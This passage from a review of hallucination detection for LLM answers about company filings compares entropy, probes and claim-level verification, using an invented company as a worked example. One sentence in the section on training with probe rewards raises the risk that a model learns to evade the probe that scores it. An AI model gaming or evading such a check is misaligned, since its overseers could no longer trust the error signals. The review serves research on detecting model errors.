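| Semantic entropy probe | 0 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy did worse than perplexity on all four models, even though perplexity needs no extra answers and doesn't separate wording from meaning. Unlike in the 2024 tests, Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten, included multiple-choice questions, where there is little wording to vary, and supplied passages for some questions. On RAGTruth, a set of answers written from retrieved documents, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61, compared with 0.62 to 0.74 for perplexity.

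*BEACON* (2026) reports a similar figure, 0.60, for semantic entropy on its own benchmark. The paper's best run combined semantic entropy with 30 other features, such as whether answers stay the same when someone rephrases the question, and reached 0.82. Semantic entropy may therefore be more useful as one signal among several than as a detector alone.

### Cheaper substitutes

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, and grouping them adds to that. In the worst case, the second model has to check all 45 pairs of answers in both directions. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) counts one model run for perplexity, two for asking a model to judge its own answer, and one per sample for semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT.

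One way to reduce computation is to draw fewer samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimated semantic entropy with Bayesian statistics and matched the usual performance with 41% fewer generated answers on average.

Once trained, a semantic entropy probe doesn't need to sample several answers to a question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) first computed semantic entropy for a set of questions by the slower method of sampling several answers to each, and labelled each result high or low. They then trained a simple linear classifier to predict the label from the model's activations during a single answer. Nobody has to mark the answers right or wrong, so a firm could train a probe on its own questions without knowing the correct answers.

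The probe can work before the model writes its first token, so a system could use it to decide whether to search before answering. In one experiment, adding a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training had included no passages. On types of question absent from training, the probe's AUROC was higher than that of a similar probe trained on correctness, by 8 points for Llama 2 7B and 10 points for Mistral 7B. The semantic entropy probe did not match full sampling, and it shares a weakness with semantic entropy itself, since even a perfect probe would predict low entropy for a wrong figure that the model always repeats.

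Diversion decoding tests how hard it is to make a model change its answer. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding* (Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) has the model answer once, always taking the most probable token, and then answer again while software blocks anything too similar to the first answer. When the software blocked "Paris" as the capital of France, the model kept returning to it, at one point with "(drumroll please)... Par-ee". On a question about the end of Prohibition, the model switched from Mississippi to Utah after two rejections. A classifier turns six features of the second attempt, such as the number of blocked tokens and their probabilities, into a score.

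| Method | Text generated, relative to one answer | Also needs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 10 times | A model to judge entailment | 0.72 on Llama 2 7B and 13B |
| Bayesian estimate | About 6 times | A model to judge entailment | Same as standard estimate |
| Semantic entropy probe | 1 time | Internal activations, training | 0.65–0.81 in Li and colleagues' test |
| Diversion decoding | 3.6 times (median) | Token probabilities, labelled answers | 0.75 on Llama 2 7B, 0.78 on 13B |

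The comparison in the first and last rows is tilted towards diversion decoding, because Abdeen and colleagues trained its classifier on 1,300 labelled TriviaQA questions and tested it on 3,600 others from the same dataset, while semantic entropy had no training. They also counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference exceeded 0.3. This is reasonable for short trivia answers but would fail on figures. "Revenue was $412 million" would pass as correct when the reference is "Revenue was $398 million", because three of its four words match. A model that is confident in the wrong figure would presumably also be as hard to divert as one that is confident in a correct trivia answer.

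### A "92%" reduction on financial questions

Singha (2025), in *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance*, tried to catch confident errors by combining semantic entropy with a measure of whether the model used its evidence. The method, ECLIPSE, compares the log-probability of an answer with and without the document:

lift = ln *p*(answer given question and document) − ln *p*(answer given question alone)

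If the 10-K raises the probability of "$398 million" from 0.05 to 0.95, the lift is ln 19, or about 2.9. If the model gives "$412 million" a probability of 0.90 with or without the 10-K, the lift is 0, which suggests that the model did not use the filing. A low lift could therefore expose an error that semantic entropy misses. But a correct figure that the model learned in training would also have a lift near 0.

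Singha took 100 questions with evidence and correct answers from company filings and earnings calls, then wrote a false version of each answer. About 35% of the false versions had a number changed by 10% to 50%, and 25% named the wrong company or executive. Another 25% reversed a claim such as "revenue decreased", and 15% added an invented fact. A logistic regression combining entropy, lift and five related features from GPT-3.5-turbo had an AUROC of 0.89 on the 200 answers, while entropy alone had 0.50.

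The 92% in the paper's subtitle comes from keeping only the 30% of answers that each method rated safest. The percentages correspond to these counts:

| Answers kept | Wrong with ECLIPSE | Wrong with entropy alone |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 | 2 (3.3%) | 26 (43.3%) |
| 180 of 200 | 80 (44.4%) | 92 (51.1%) |

The 92% reduction is the drop in the error rate from 43.3% to 3.3%. To get there, the system withheld 140 answers, 42 of which were right. Only two of the 60 answers it kept were wrong, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 11.5%. When the system kept 180 answers, all 20 it withheld were wrong. No detector could have done better by withholding 20 answers, but 44% of the remaining answers were false because half of the answers in the dataset were false.

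The baseline was also very weak. As Singha describes it, the entropy is calculated from ten new answers to the question, so it should be about the same for the true and false versions of an answer. One would therefore expect an AUROC of 0.50, and the 92% is an improvement over choosing answers at random.

A larger problem is that Singha planted these errors by altering correct answers. The result may be text that GPT-3.5-turbo would have been unlikely to write, which makes it easier to detect from probabilities. The planted numerical errors were also large, at least 10%, while Norvale's $412 million is only 3.5% above the correct figure. Singha acknowledges that the dataset lacks natural errors at scale, and that one feature penalises contradictions of the kind he planted, which may inflate the score. He presents the work as a controlled study of a mechanism, a much more modest claim than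 the subtitle's.

ECLIPSE calls the model 12 times per answer, which costs roughly one cent with GPT-3.5-turbo. It also needs token probabilities. When Singha tested it on Claude 3 Haiku with rough estimates in place of these probabilities, AUROC fell to 0.59, though the change of model may explain part of the drop.

### Could a perfect detector exist?

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) treats detection as a problem in learning theory. Its detector starts with a possibly infinite list of candidate worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. One of these is the real world. The detector receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually arrives. It can also check whether a statement is true in a given candidate world and whether the language model would ever produce it.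 After each new statement, the detector guesses whether the model hallucinates at all. It succeeds if its guesses are always right from some point on.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists exactly when a learner could identify the real world from the same true statements. A learner that has identified the real world can check the model's statements against it one by one. To prove the converse, they feed each candidate world to the detector as if it were a model's output. The detector eventually rejects any world that contains a false statement, and the incoming true statements rule out any world that lacks one of them. The first world to pass both tests is the real one. Learning theorists have known for decades that few collections of worlds allow this kind of learning.

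An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose the candidate worlds differ only in how many annual reports Norvale ever files, which could be any whole number or one every year for ever. The model is willing to state that Norvale filed a report in year 1, year 2 and every later year. After seeing true statements about years 1 to 10, the detector can't tell whether the company stopped there, which would make the model's later statements false. If it waits long enough without news, it has to conclude that the model hallucinates. Then a report for year 11 arrives. In the world where Norvale files for ever, this can happen after every report, so the guesses never settle on the right answer. (The paper's own illustration, with sets of multiples such as the even numbers, doesn't work. A learner can identify the set from the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. The theorem is unaffected.)

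The detector can succeed for any list of candidate worlds if it also receives every false statement, correctly marked as false. It then only has to check whether the model would produce any of them. In the example, a single entry recording that Norvale filed no report in year 11 would be enough.

Both results concern a detector that must judge everything a model might say without error, after seeing an unlimited number of examples. They don't rule out a detector that is usually right, or a check of one answer against one filing. Karbasi and colleagues argue that the real task should be harder, because they assume the detector has unlimited computing power and its examples contain no mistakes. They leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

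The proof suggests that the labelled errors worth collecting are those the model would make itself, because other false statements don't help the detector. An analyst's correction of a figure the model wrote is therefore a useful example. Some of Singha's altered answers may not help, because the model would never have written them.

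## Reading a model's internal state to find confident errors in financial answers

If a model gives the same wrong figure ten times, its semantic entropy is zero and its token probabilities are often high. Its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token, might still differ from those behind a correct answer. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested this on questions about real company filings. The models made these errors on their own, unlike the errors that Singha planted.

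### Unanimous and wrong, with the filing in the prompt

Each question came with an excerpt from a filing, including a table, and asked the model to calculate a figure, such as a percentage change or a share of a total. The model reasoned step by step and finished with one number. Because the excerpt was supplied, retrieval had in effect already succeeded, and the remaining errors came mostly from how the model used the text.

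Wang's main dataset was about 6,100 questions from FinQA, which financial analysts wrote about S&P 500 companies' filings from 1999 to 2019. Another 1,138 questions, about tables in annual reports, came from TAT-QA. Both sets came from a financial benchmark by Xie and colleagues that is also named FLARE. The models were Qwen3-8B (with its reasoning mode switched off), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

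A program marked an answer correct if it was within 2% of the reference, either as written or after being multiplied or divided by 100 or 1,000. The rescaling was included because a model may write 7.6% where the reference has 0.076. For Norvale Tools, the invented company with revenue of $398 million, an answer of $412 million would fail, but "$398 thousand" would pass. Only about 1% of FinQA answers were marked correct because of a doubtful rescaling like this, and counting them all as errors did not weaken the main result. Wang estimates that 4% to 6% of the labels are wrong.

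Wang measured confidence by having each model answer the question eight more times with random sampling. An answer counted as confident if all eight agreed with the original. The last two rows below can be calculated from the others.

| FinQA | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 64% | 58% | 30% |
| Unanimous and wrong | 19% | 14% | 5% |
| Not unanimous, right | 6% | 10% | 30% |
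| Not unanimous, wrong | 11% | 18% | 35% |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 23% | about 20% | 15% |
| Share of wrong answers that are unanimous | 62% | 44% | 13% |

Between 5% and 19% of all FinQA answers were unanimous and wrong. A detector that looks for disagreement between samples would miss roughly three in five of Qwen3-8B's errors. Llama made more errors, but its samples disagreed on most of them, so sampling suits it much better. On TAT-QA, where all three models were more accurate, 4% to 7% of answers were unanimous and wrong.

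### The probe and P(True)

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer of the network adds to it. In these models the list has 3,584 or 4,096 entries. Wang read it at a layer two-thirds of the way through the network and averaged it over all the tokens the model had written, reasoning included. Call this average *h*. The probe, a small classifier trained on these activations, computes

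score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*z*)

Here *w* holds one weight for each entry of *h*, *w* · *h* is the sum of each entry times its weight, and *b* is a constant. Logistic regression fits *w* and *b* so that right answers in the training data tend to score high and wrong ones low.

If *h* and *w* had only three entries each, *h* might be (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), *w* might be (0.8, 0.5, −0.6) and *b* might be 0.2. The sum is 0.4 − 0.6 − 1.2 + 0.2 = −1.2, and σ turns it into a score of 0.23. The score is for ranking answers. It isn't a 23% chance of being right, because right and wrong answers had equal total weight in training even though right ones are more common.

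Wang compared the probe with four signals from the model's output. One is P(True), for which the model sees the question, the excerpt and its own answer in a new prompt and has to reply "True" or "False":

P(True) = probability of "True" ÷ (probability of "True" + probability of "False")

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.60 and "False" 0.20, P(True) is 0.75. The other three signals are the average log-probability of all the tokens, the average over the final answer alone, and the lowest log-probability in the final answer. Wang also trained a classifier to combine all four. This makes the comparison with the probe fairer, since the probe is trained on graded answers and the single signals aren't.

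The probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. P(True) requires the model to process the whole excerpt a second time.

### How much a probe can score without reading anything useful

A probe can reach an AUROC above 0.5 by detecting features of the text. Models are more likely to make mistakes on long questions with several steps, and even an untrained model's activations vary with the text. Wang therefore trained the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised copy of Qwen3-8B, and that probe had an AUROC of 0.625.

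That control used a pilot of only 800 questions. On the full FinQA data, a probe on the token embeddings, before any layer had combined information from different tokens, had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.70. So a probe that scores 0.75 is only 0.05 to 0.08 better than one that uses the obvious clues, although it is 0.25 above chance. When Wang scrambled the labels, the score fell to about 0.5, as it should.

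Training and testing a detector on questions about the same document can also inflate its score. Wang kept each document's questions together in either the training set or the test set, and found that an ordinary random split would have raised the score by up to 0.03. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, describe a similar problem in studies that sample several answers per question and split the answers at random, which puts answers to the same question in both sets.

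### What the probe found among unanimous answers

The table gives AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones among the unanimous answers only. The "before answering" probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

| Dataset and model | Best output signal | Four output signals combined | Probe before answering | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
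| FinQA, Gemma 2 9B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| FinQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| TAT-QA, Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| TAT-QA, Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| TAT-QA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

On FinQA, the probe beat the best output signal by 0.13 to 0.15, well outside the margin of error for all three models. The TAT-QA results are much less certain. Each is based on 44 to 74 wrong answers, and for two of the models the probe's lead could be due to chance.

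The probe's advantage also shrinks when the samples disagree. There, it led the best output signal by only 0.05 to 0.06 on FinQA, and on TAT-QA the combined output signals did better than the probe for every model. Over all of Llama's FinQA answers, counting how many of the eight samples agreed gave an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.76 for the probe, but this requires generating eight extra answers.

The probe in the "before answering" column must be recognising the kinds of question that the model tends to get wrong, because it can't detect a slip in a calculation that hasn't started. On FinQA, it accounts for most of the lead. Reading the answer as well added about 0.04 for Qwen3-8B and Gemma, and almost nothing for Llama. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) also scores questions before the model answers them.

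Sharma and colleagues propose a test that separates the two abilities by comparing only answers to the same question. A detector that has learned only which questions are hard scores 0.5. Wang doesn't report this measure. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states (another name for these activations) added little early in the reasoning once the baseline included question difficulty, but they could still separate two answers to the same question. Knowing which questions are risky may be enough to rank answers for review, but it wouldn't help in choosing between $398 million and $412 million as the answer to one question.

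The probe's measured advantage also depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) used a baseline that included the text of the question and answer, output probabilities, and agreement between samples. Adding hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.004 when models had to recall cybersecurity identifiers, and by 0.039 in a multiple-choice test with Llama 3.1 8B. The first gain was small partly because the baseline was already near perfect. With a Qwen model, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. None of the four output signals in the FinQA study uses the wording of the question, and a classifier that did might well close part of the gap between those signals and the probe.

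### Which errors it finds

Wang sorted the unanimous FinQA errors into five types, which the table illustrates with invented examples. Suppose a model has to calculate the percentage change in Norvale's revenue, which rose from $370 million to $398 million. The right answer is 7.6%. The ranges cover all three models, but those for scale errors and abstentions exclude Llama, which had too few to score.

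| Type | Example | Share of unanimous errors | Probe | Combined output signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 7.0%, from dividing by 398 instead of 370 | 38–53% | 0.70–0.74 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Selection | 9.9%, from using an earlier year's $362 million | 27–38% | 0.66–0.76 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Sign | −7.6% | 11–12% | 0.74–0.81 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Abstention | "The filing does not provide this figure" | 4–10% | 0.83–0.98 | 0.84–0.96 |
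| Scale | 0.76% | 3–4% | 0.72–0.73 | 0.68–0.73 |

The probe helps most with computation and sign errors, where the output signals are nearly useless. Its advantage over those signals is smaller for selection errors. A model that used the $412 million it had memorized from the news instead of the figure in the filing would make a selection error, because the correct figure would never appear in its reasoning.

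Counting abstentions as confident errors is odd because they warn the reader, but removing them changed the probe's lead by only about 0.01.

### A probe trained on one set of questions

A probe trained on FinQA and tested on TAT-QA, or the other way round, lost 0.07 to 0.16 AUROC and then usually did worse than the output signals, which need no training. These datasets are similar, since both consist of questions about numbers from company reports. A firm's own questions could easily differ more from the probe's training data.

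The firm would therefore have to train a probe on graded answers to its own questions. Wang trained each FinQA probe on about 4,900 graded answers. Fewer may be enough, but the study doesn't test how few. The firm would also need a new probe whenever it changed models, because the weights in *w* are specific to one network's activations.

### What this implies for FLARE

FLARE searches when the probability of any token in a draft sentence falls below a threshold. One of Wang's output signals, the lowest token log-probability in the final answer, is similar to this trigger. Among unanimous FinQA answers, the best output signal reached only 0.55 to 0.62, so the lowest token log-probability can't have done better. FLARE would probably not run a search for many of these errors.

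This is an inference, because Wang didn't run FLARE. FLARE checks every sentence, including the reasoning, while this signal covers only the final answer, so a low-confidence word in the reasoning might trigger a search. But retrieving an excerpt the model already had wouldn't correct a division by the wrong year's revenue.

No published trial seems to have tested FLARE itself on company filings. *HC-RAG* (2026) and *FinGround* (2026), which present systems for answering questions about these filings, list Self-RAG as a baseline but not FLARE. Self-RAG trains a model to decide when to retrieve.

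Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*. They wrote 50 questions about one 81-page annual report and had four models answer with and without the relevant pages. They then tested whether a detector could identify, from token probabilities alone, the answers written without those pages. The average entropy per token, calculated from the 15 most probable tokens at each position, had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.91. A second version weighted the most probable, second most probable and lower-ranked tokens differently, and also used the highest values in the answer so that a single doubtful word could affect the score. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.94, although it was trained on general trivia.

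The test covered only one report, and the task was to detect missing pages rather than wrong answers. But it supports the idea behind FLARE, since the models were less certain when the filing was missing. Together with the FinQA results, it suggests that token probabilities are a fair guide to whether a model needs a document but a poor guide to whether it has used the document properly. Moslonka and colleagues warn that their method will miss errors the model makes with high certainty.

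### Reviewing 200 answers out of 1,000

AUROC doesn't measure how many errors will get past a firm's analysts. Suppose Qwen3-8B answers 1,000 FinQA-style questions. At its accuracy of 69.9%, about 301 answers are wrong, and about 186 of those are unanimous. Suppose also that the analysts have time to check 200 answers and correct every error they see. The table applies the detection rates Wang measured and includes random order and a perfect ranking for comparison.

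| Order of review | Errors caught | Errors left in the other 800 | Unanimous errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60 | 241 (30%) | 37 |
| P(True) | 111 | 190 (24%) | 43 |
| Combined output signals | 114 | 187 (23%) | 47 |
| Probe before answering | 114 | 187 (23%) | 71 |
| Probe on the answer | 135 | 166 (21%) | 74 |
| Perfect ranking | 200 | 101 (13%) | up to 186 |

When analysts use the probe to decide which 200 answers to check, 135 of those answers are wrong, compared with 60 if they check in random order. But 21% of the 800 unchecked answers are still wrong. For about 112 of these 166 remaining errors, the model gives the same wrong answer every time, so asking it again wouldn't expose them.

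Each additional batch of reviews finds fewer errors. The first 100 answers reviewed contain about 81 errors, the next 100 about 54 and the third 100 about 40. After 300 reviews, 18% of the remaining 700 answers are wrong. Even a perfect ranking would leave 101 of the 301 errors after 200 reviews. At this error rate, the firm would gain more from improving the model than from improving the detector.

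The gain also depends on the model. At the same budget, probe ranking caught 44% of Gemma's errors, against 38% for the combined output signals. For Llama, both caught 38%. Wang also tried using part of the budget for visibly uncertain answers and the rest for answers chosen by the probe's ranking, but this did not reliably improve the results.

### Larger models and longer answers

The FinQA models are small, and each of their answers is a single number. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) applies probes to models of up to 70 billion parameters as those models write several paragraphs. The probe scores each token as the model produces it to detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. For training data, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and marked each entity in the text as supported or not.

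An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. Training initially requires a high score on every token of a false entity, then gradually shifts to requiring only one, because the error may lie in just part of the entity, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". The same reasoning would apply to a revenue figure.

The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. LoRA adjusts a model by adding a small set of trainable weights to its layers. It makes the probe more accurate but can change what the model writes, so the team tested penalties for departing from the original output.

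| Test | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The uncertainty measures, including semantic entropy, did much worse on long answers than on trivia, while the probes held up fairly well. Probes trained only on short answers were about 0.10 behind on long ones.

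These scores are better than Wang's, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. They still fall some way short of what a bank would need. On LongFact, the best probe caught 72% of false entities when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of sound ones. Claude's labels were also imperfect. A human checker agreed with them on 84% of 50 entities, and in a test with planted errors, Claude found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

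The focus on invented entities is a bigger drawback for filings. If a model gives $370 million as Norvale's revenue for 2023, the company, the year and the figure may all be real even though the figure was not Norvale's revenue that year. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such errors, and the selection errors Wang describes are often of this kind.

Detectors from 2026 use more of the model's internal state than a single average. Sharma and colleagues' LOTUS takes the highest and other extreme activations from nine layers, compresses them to 896 numbers and feeds them to a standard classifier. *FLaG* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines hidden states with seven other measurements, including the lowest token log-probability and the share of tokens below a fixed threshold. Both papers report better results than earlier detectors. Combining signals may bring only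 a modest gain on filings. When Wang added the output signals to the FinQA probe, AUROC over all answers rose by 0.01 to 0.03.

### Closed models

All of these probes need the model's activations, which a firm can read only if it runs the model itself. Of the methods in the study, Wang considers only P(True) and token probabilities viable for closed commercial models.

A firm may be able to get round this by passing a closed model's answer through an open model and reading the open model's activations. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model also worked on text that another model had written, usually with a loss of only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. This method requires an extra pass, and the probes did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones, possibly because the small model being probed hadn't learned the facts. The team didn't test the method on financial calculations.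 An open model's "before answering" probe also seems unlikely to transfer well, because the questions that an 8-billion-parameter model gets wrong may be easy for a much larger one.

### From a warning to a correction

The simplest way to act on a probe's warning is to have the model stop answering. Obeso and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B do this as soon as the probe's score for any token passed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those attempts right. A stricter threshold raised that accuracy, but any meaningful cut in false answers also removed about half of the correct ones.

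Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) went further in *Features as Rewards* and trained a model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, to repair its own text. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. One probe locates each factual claim and another estimates whether it is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model must keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes rate the retractions and corrections, and those ratings served as the reward in reinforcement learning. Over the first 300 steps, computing the rewards cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini 2.5 Pro check each repair on the web.

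The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Out of every 100 false claims, training alone removed 10 and the repairs themselves removed 13. Leaving the repairs in the text while the model was still writing removed another 35, because it seems to have made the model less likely to make false claims afterwards. The complete system also made slightly fewer claims overall, 59 per answer instead of 64.

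The repairs were the weak part. The probes caught 56% of the false claims that the trained model still made. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. Gemini with web search produced these figures and also labelled the training data, so any systematic mistakes it makes would affect both. A model trained against a probe may also learn to evade it. To prevent this, the team ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, and they saw no sign of evasion.

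A model that corrects itself from memory can't supply a figure it never learned. For Norvale, it would be safer to withdraw the $412 million figure and look in the 10-K. SeaKR, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested, already searches when activations differ between repeated attempts, so it could miss an error that the model makes every time. A trained probe could replace FLARE's threshold, but it would still need to distinguish a missing document, which requires a search, from a calculation error, which requires redoing the calculation in code or sending it to an analyst.

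## How FinGround checks and rewrites an answer claim by claim

In claim-level verification, software splits an answer into single claims and checks each one against evidence, regardless of the model's confidence. For example, if a model divides by the wrong year's revenue, a program can find the mistake by redoing the division. *FinGround*, by Guo, Wu and Yiu, describes a system that checks answers about company filings this way and rewrites the claims that fail. They present the system partly as a way to meet the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

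FinGround takes its two main ideas from methods published in 2023. FActScore, by Min and colleagues, splits a text into atomic claims, each stating one fact, and measures the share that the evidence supports. RARR, by Gao and colleagues, looks up evidence for a model's claims and revises the unsupported ones while changing as little else as possible.

### The three stages

The first stage finds evidence. A small classifier sorts questions into simple, moderate and complex, and it chose the right category 89% of the time. For a simple question, the software runs a keyword search for one passage. For a moderate one, it adds a search by meaning and a search for tables, which compares the question with both the cells and the column headers:

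table similarity = 0.6 × similarity to the cells + 0.4 × similarity to the headers

For complex questions, the system alternates between searching and reasoning. When it splits a filing into passages, it keeps each table's rows and headers together so later stages can cite a single cell.

The second stage splits the model's answer into atomic claims and sorts them into six types. The examples below use Norvale Tools, the invented company with revenue of $398 million.

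| Type | Invented example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Revenue was $412 million | Compare the value with a table cell |
| Temporal | Revenue fell in the third quarter | Compare the period |
| Entity-attribute | Ana Ruiz is the chief financial officer | Match the name and the role |
| Comparative | Revenue grew 15% from the year before | Redo the comparison |
| Regulatory | An SEC rule requires this disclosure | Look up the rule in a database |
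| Computational | Gross margin was 41.7% | Rebuild the formula and calculate again |

One model matches each claim to the most relevant evidence. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, labels the claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The team trained it to imitate GPT-4o's labels, which cut the cost from $0.047 to $0.003 per question. A claim is unverifiable if the search found no relevant evidence, and FinGround treats such claims as failures.

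In the third stage, the software finds the failed claim in the answer, searches again if necessary, and replaces only that claim, citing a paragraph or table cell. If two filings disagree because the company restated a figure, it uses the more recent filing and flags the conflict. If three or more claims fail, it rewrites the whole answer. A firm can also choose a "flag-only" mode, which removes failed claims without replacing them.

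### Recalculating a gross margin

Suppose an analyst asks for Norvale's gross margin, and the model answers: "Gross margin was 41.7% in fiscal 2023, up from 38.4% in fiscal 2022." The 10-K contains this table, in millions of dollars:

| | 2023 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 398 | 370 |
| Cost of sales | 240 | 228 |

FinGround splits the sentence into three claims, one for each margin and one for the increase. For the first, it picks the matching formula from a library of 47 templates and fills in the values from the table:

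gross margin = (revenue − cost of sales) ÷ revenue = (398 − 240) ÷ 398 = 39.7%

The model's figure of 41.7% is 5% higher than 39.7%, which is outside the 0.5% tolerance, so the claim fails. The model used the preliminary revenue of $412 million from the news, which gives (412 − 240) ÷ 412 = 41.7%. FinGround doesn't need to identify the cause of the error, and it would reject the figure even if the model had repeated 41.7% ten times. The other two claims pass, because (370 − 228) ÷ 370 is 38.4% and 39.7% is still an increase from that. The corrected answer gives 39.7% and cites the two cells in the 2023 column.

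*FinGround* doesn't specify whether its 0.5% tolerance for rounding is a share of the correct value, which would accept 39.5% to 39.9%, or percentage points, which would accept 39.2% to 40.2%. On the stricter reading, "roughly 40%" would fail even though most analysts would accept it. Hedged wording of this kind caused 52% of the system's false alarms. Other studies use wider tolerances. *FinVerify* (2026), a framework for verifying the answers of financial agents, labels a figure in its test data as correct if it is within 1% or one unit of the reference, and Wang's study of confident errors allowed 2%. Error rates measured with different tolerances aren't directly comparable.

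Recalculation also depends on choosing the right formula. FinGround looks for the formula that the answer implies. If the analyst asks for gross margin and the model gives a correctly labelled operating margin, the recalculation may confirm a figure that answers a different question. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) avoids this by working out the required formula independently of the answer. It takes the values from XBRL, the machine-readable tags that companies attach to figures in their filings.

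### Fewer unsupported claims, but few extra right answers

The team tested FinGround on FinQA, TAT-QA and FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about SEC filings. The hallucination rate is the percentage of claims in the answers that are contradicted or unverifiable, while accuracy is the percentage of questions answered correctly. These are the FinQA results:

| System | Hallucination rate | Accuracy |
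|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its original retrieval | 18.6% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o with FinGround's retrieval | 11.3% | 75.8% |
| FinGround, flag-only | 3.6% | 70.2% |
| FinGround, with rewriting | 3.6% | 75.1% |

FinGround removed about four fifths of the unsupported claims, but accuracy rose by only 1.7 points. Removing unsupported claims doesn't always make an answer more accurate. If the analyst asks about 2023 and the answer is "Gross margin was 38.4% in fiscal 2022", every claim may be supported, but the question is still unanswered. An answer can also give the right margin and add an unsupported explanation for it. Deleting the explanation lowers the hallucination rate but doesn't change accuracy.

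In the flag-only row, deleting failed claims was enough to lower the hallucination rate to 3.6%, but accuracy fell below that of GPT-4o alone because some of the deleted claims were attempts to answer the question.

The second row separates the effect of better retrieval from that of checking. Better retrieval accounts for 7.3 points of the 15-point fall in the hallucination rate, and checking and rewriting account for the other 7.7. The whole gain in accuracy on FinQA came from better retrieval, which added 2.4 points. Checking and rewriting then lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error.

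The paper also reports an "unconditional" accuracy over all three datasets of 71.2% for FinGround and 71.9% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's figure is the plain average of its three scores. The same average for FinGround would be 73.8%, so its unconditional figure must include a deduction, probably for questions on which the system withheld an answer.

There are two reasons for some caution about the hallucination rates. The flag-only and rewriting versions have identical rates on all three datasets (3.6%, 3.8% and 4.9%), although rewriting adds new claims, some of them wrong, and deletion doesn't. The paper also doesn't name the model that judged the final answers. If the same detector chose which claims to rewrite and judged the final answers, the score would leave out any error it missed the first time.

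### Figures that are nearly right

To test the detector separately, the team had three finance experts label the claims in 1,200 answers written by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, because existing financial benchmarks, such as PHANTOM and FAITH, don't label individual claims. The detector had a precision of 92.7% and a recall of 90.2%.

Recall fell to 71.4% on a separate set of 50 claims whose wrong values were within 5% of the true ones. The paper reports a margin of error of 6.3 points for this result, but with 50 claims a 95% margin would be about twice that. Most of the missed errors were percentages off by at most 0.3 points or money amounts within 2% of the true value. Norvale's $412 million is the kind of error this test covers.

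The learned model that matches claims to evidence can treat two similar figures, such as 412 and 398, as the same fact in different words. A program that simply compared the numbers would never miss the difference. The team found that explicit numerical thresholds caught 89% of the near misses but raised the false-positive rate by 8.3 percentage points.

A headline figure in *FinGround* is that detectors that treat all claims alike miss 43% of computational errors, but this comes from only 200 claims. On those, a checker in the style of FActScore caught 57% of the errors and FinGround caught all of them. On the larger test, FinGround's F1 for computational claims was 90.2%, so it doesn't catch every such error.

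### When the correction is wrong

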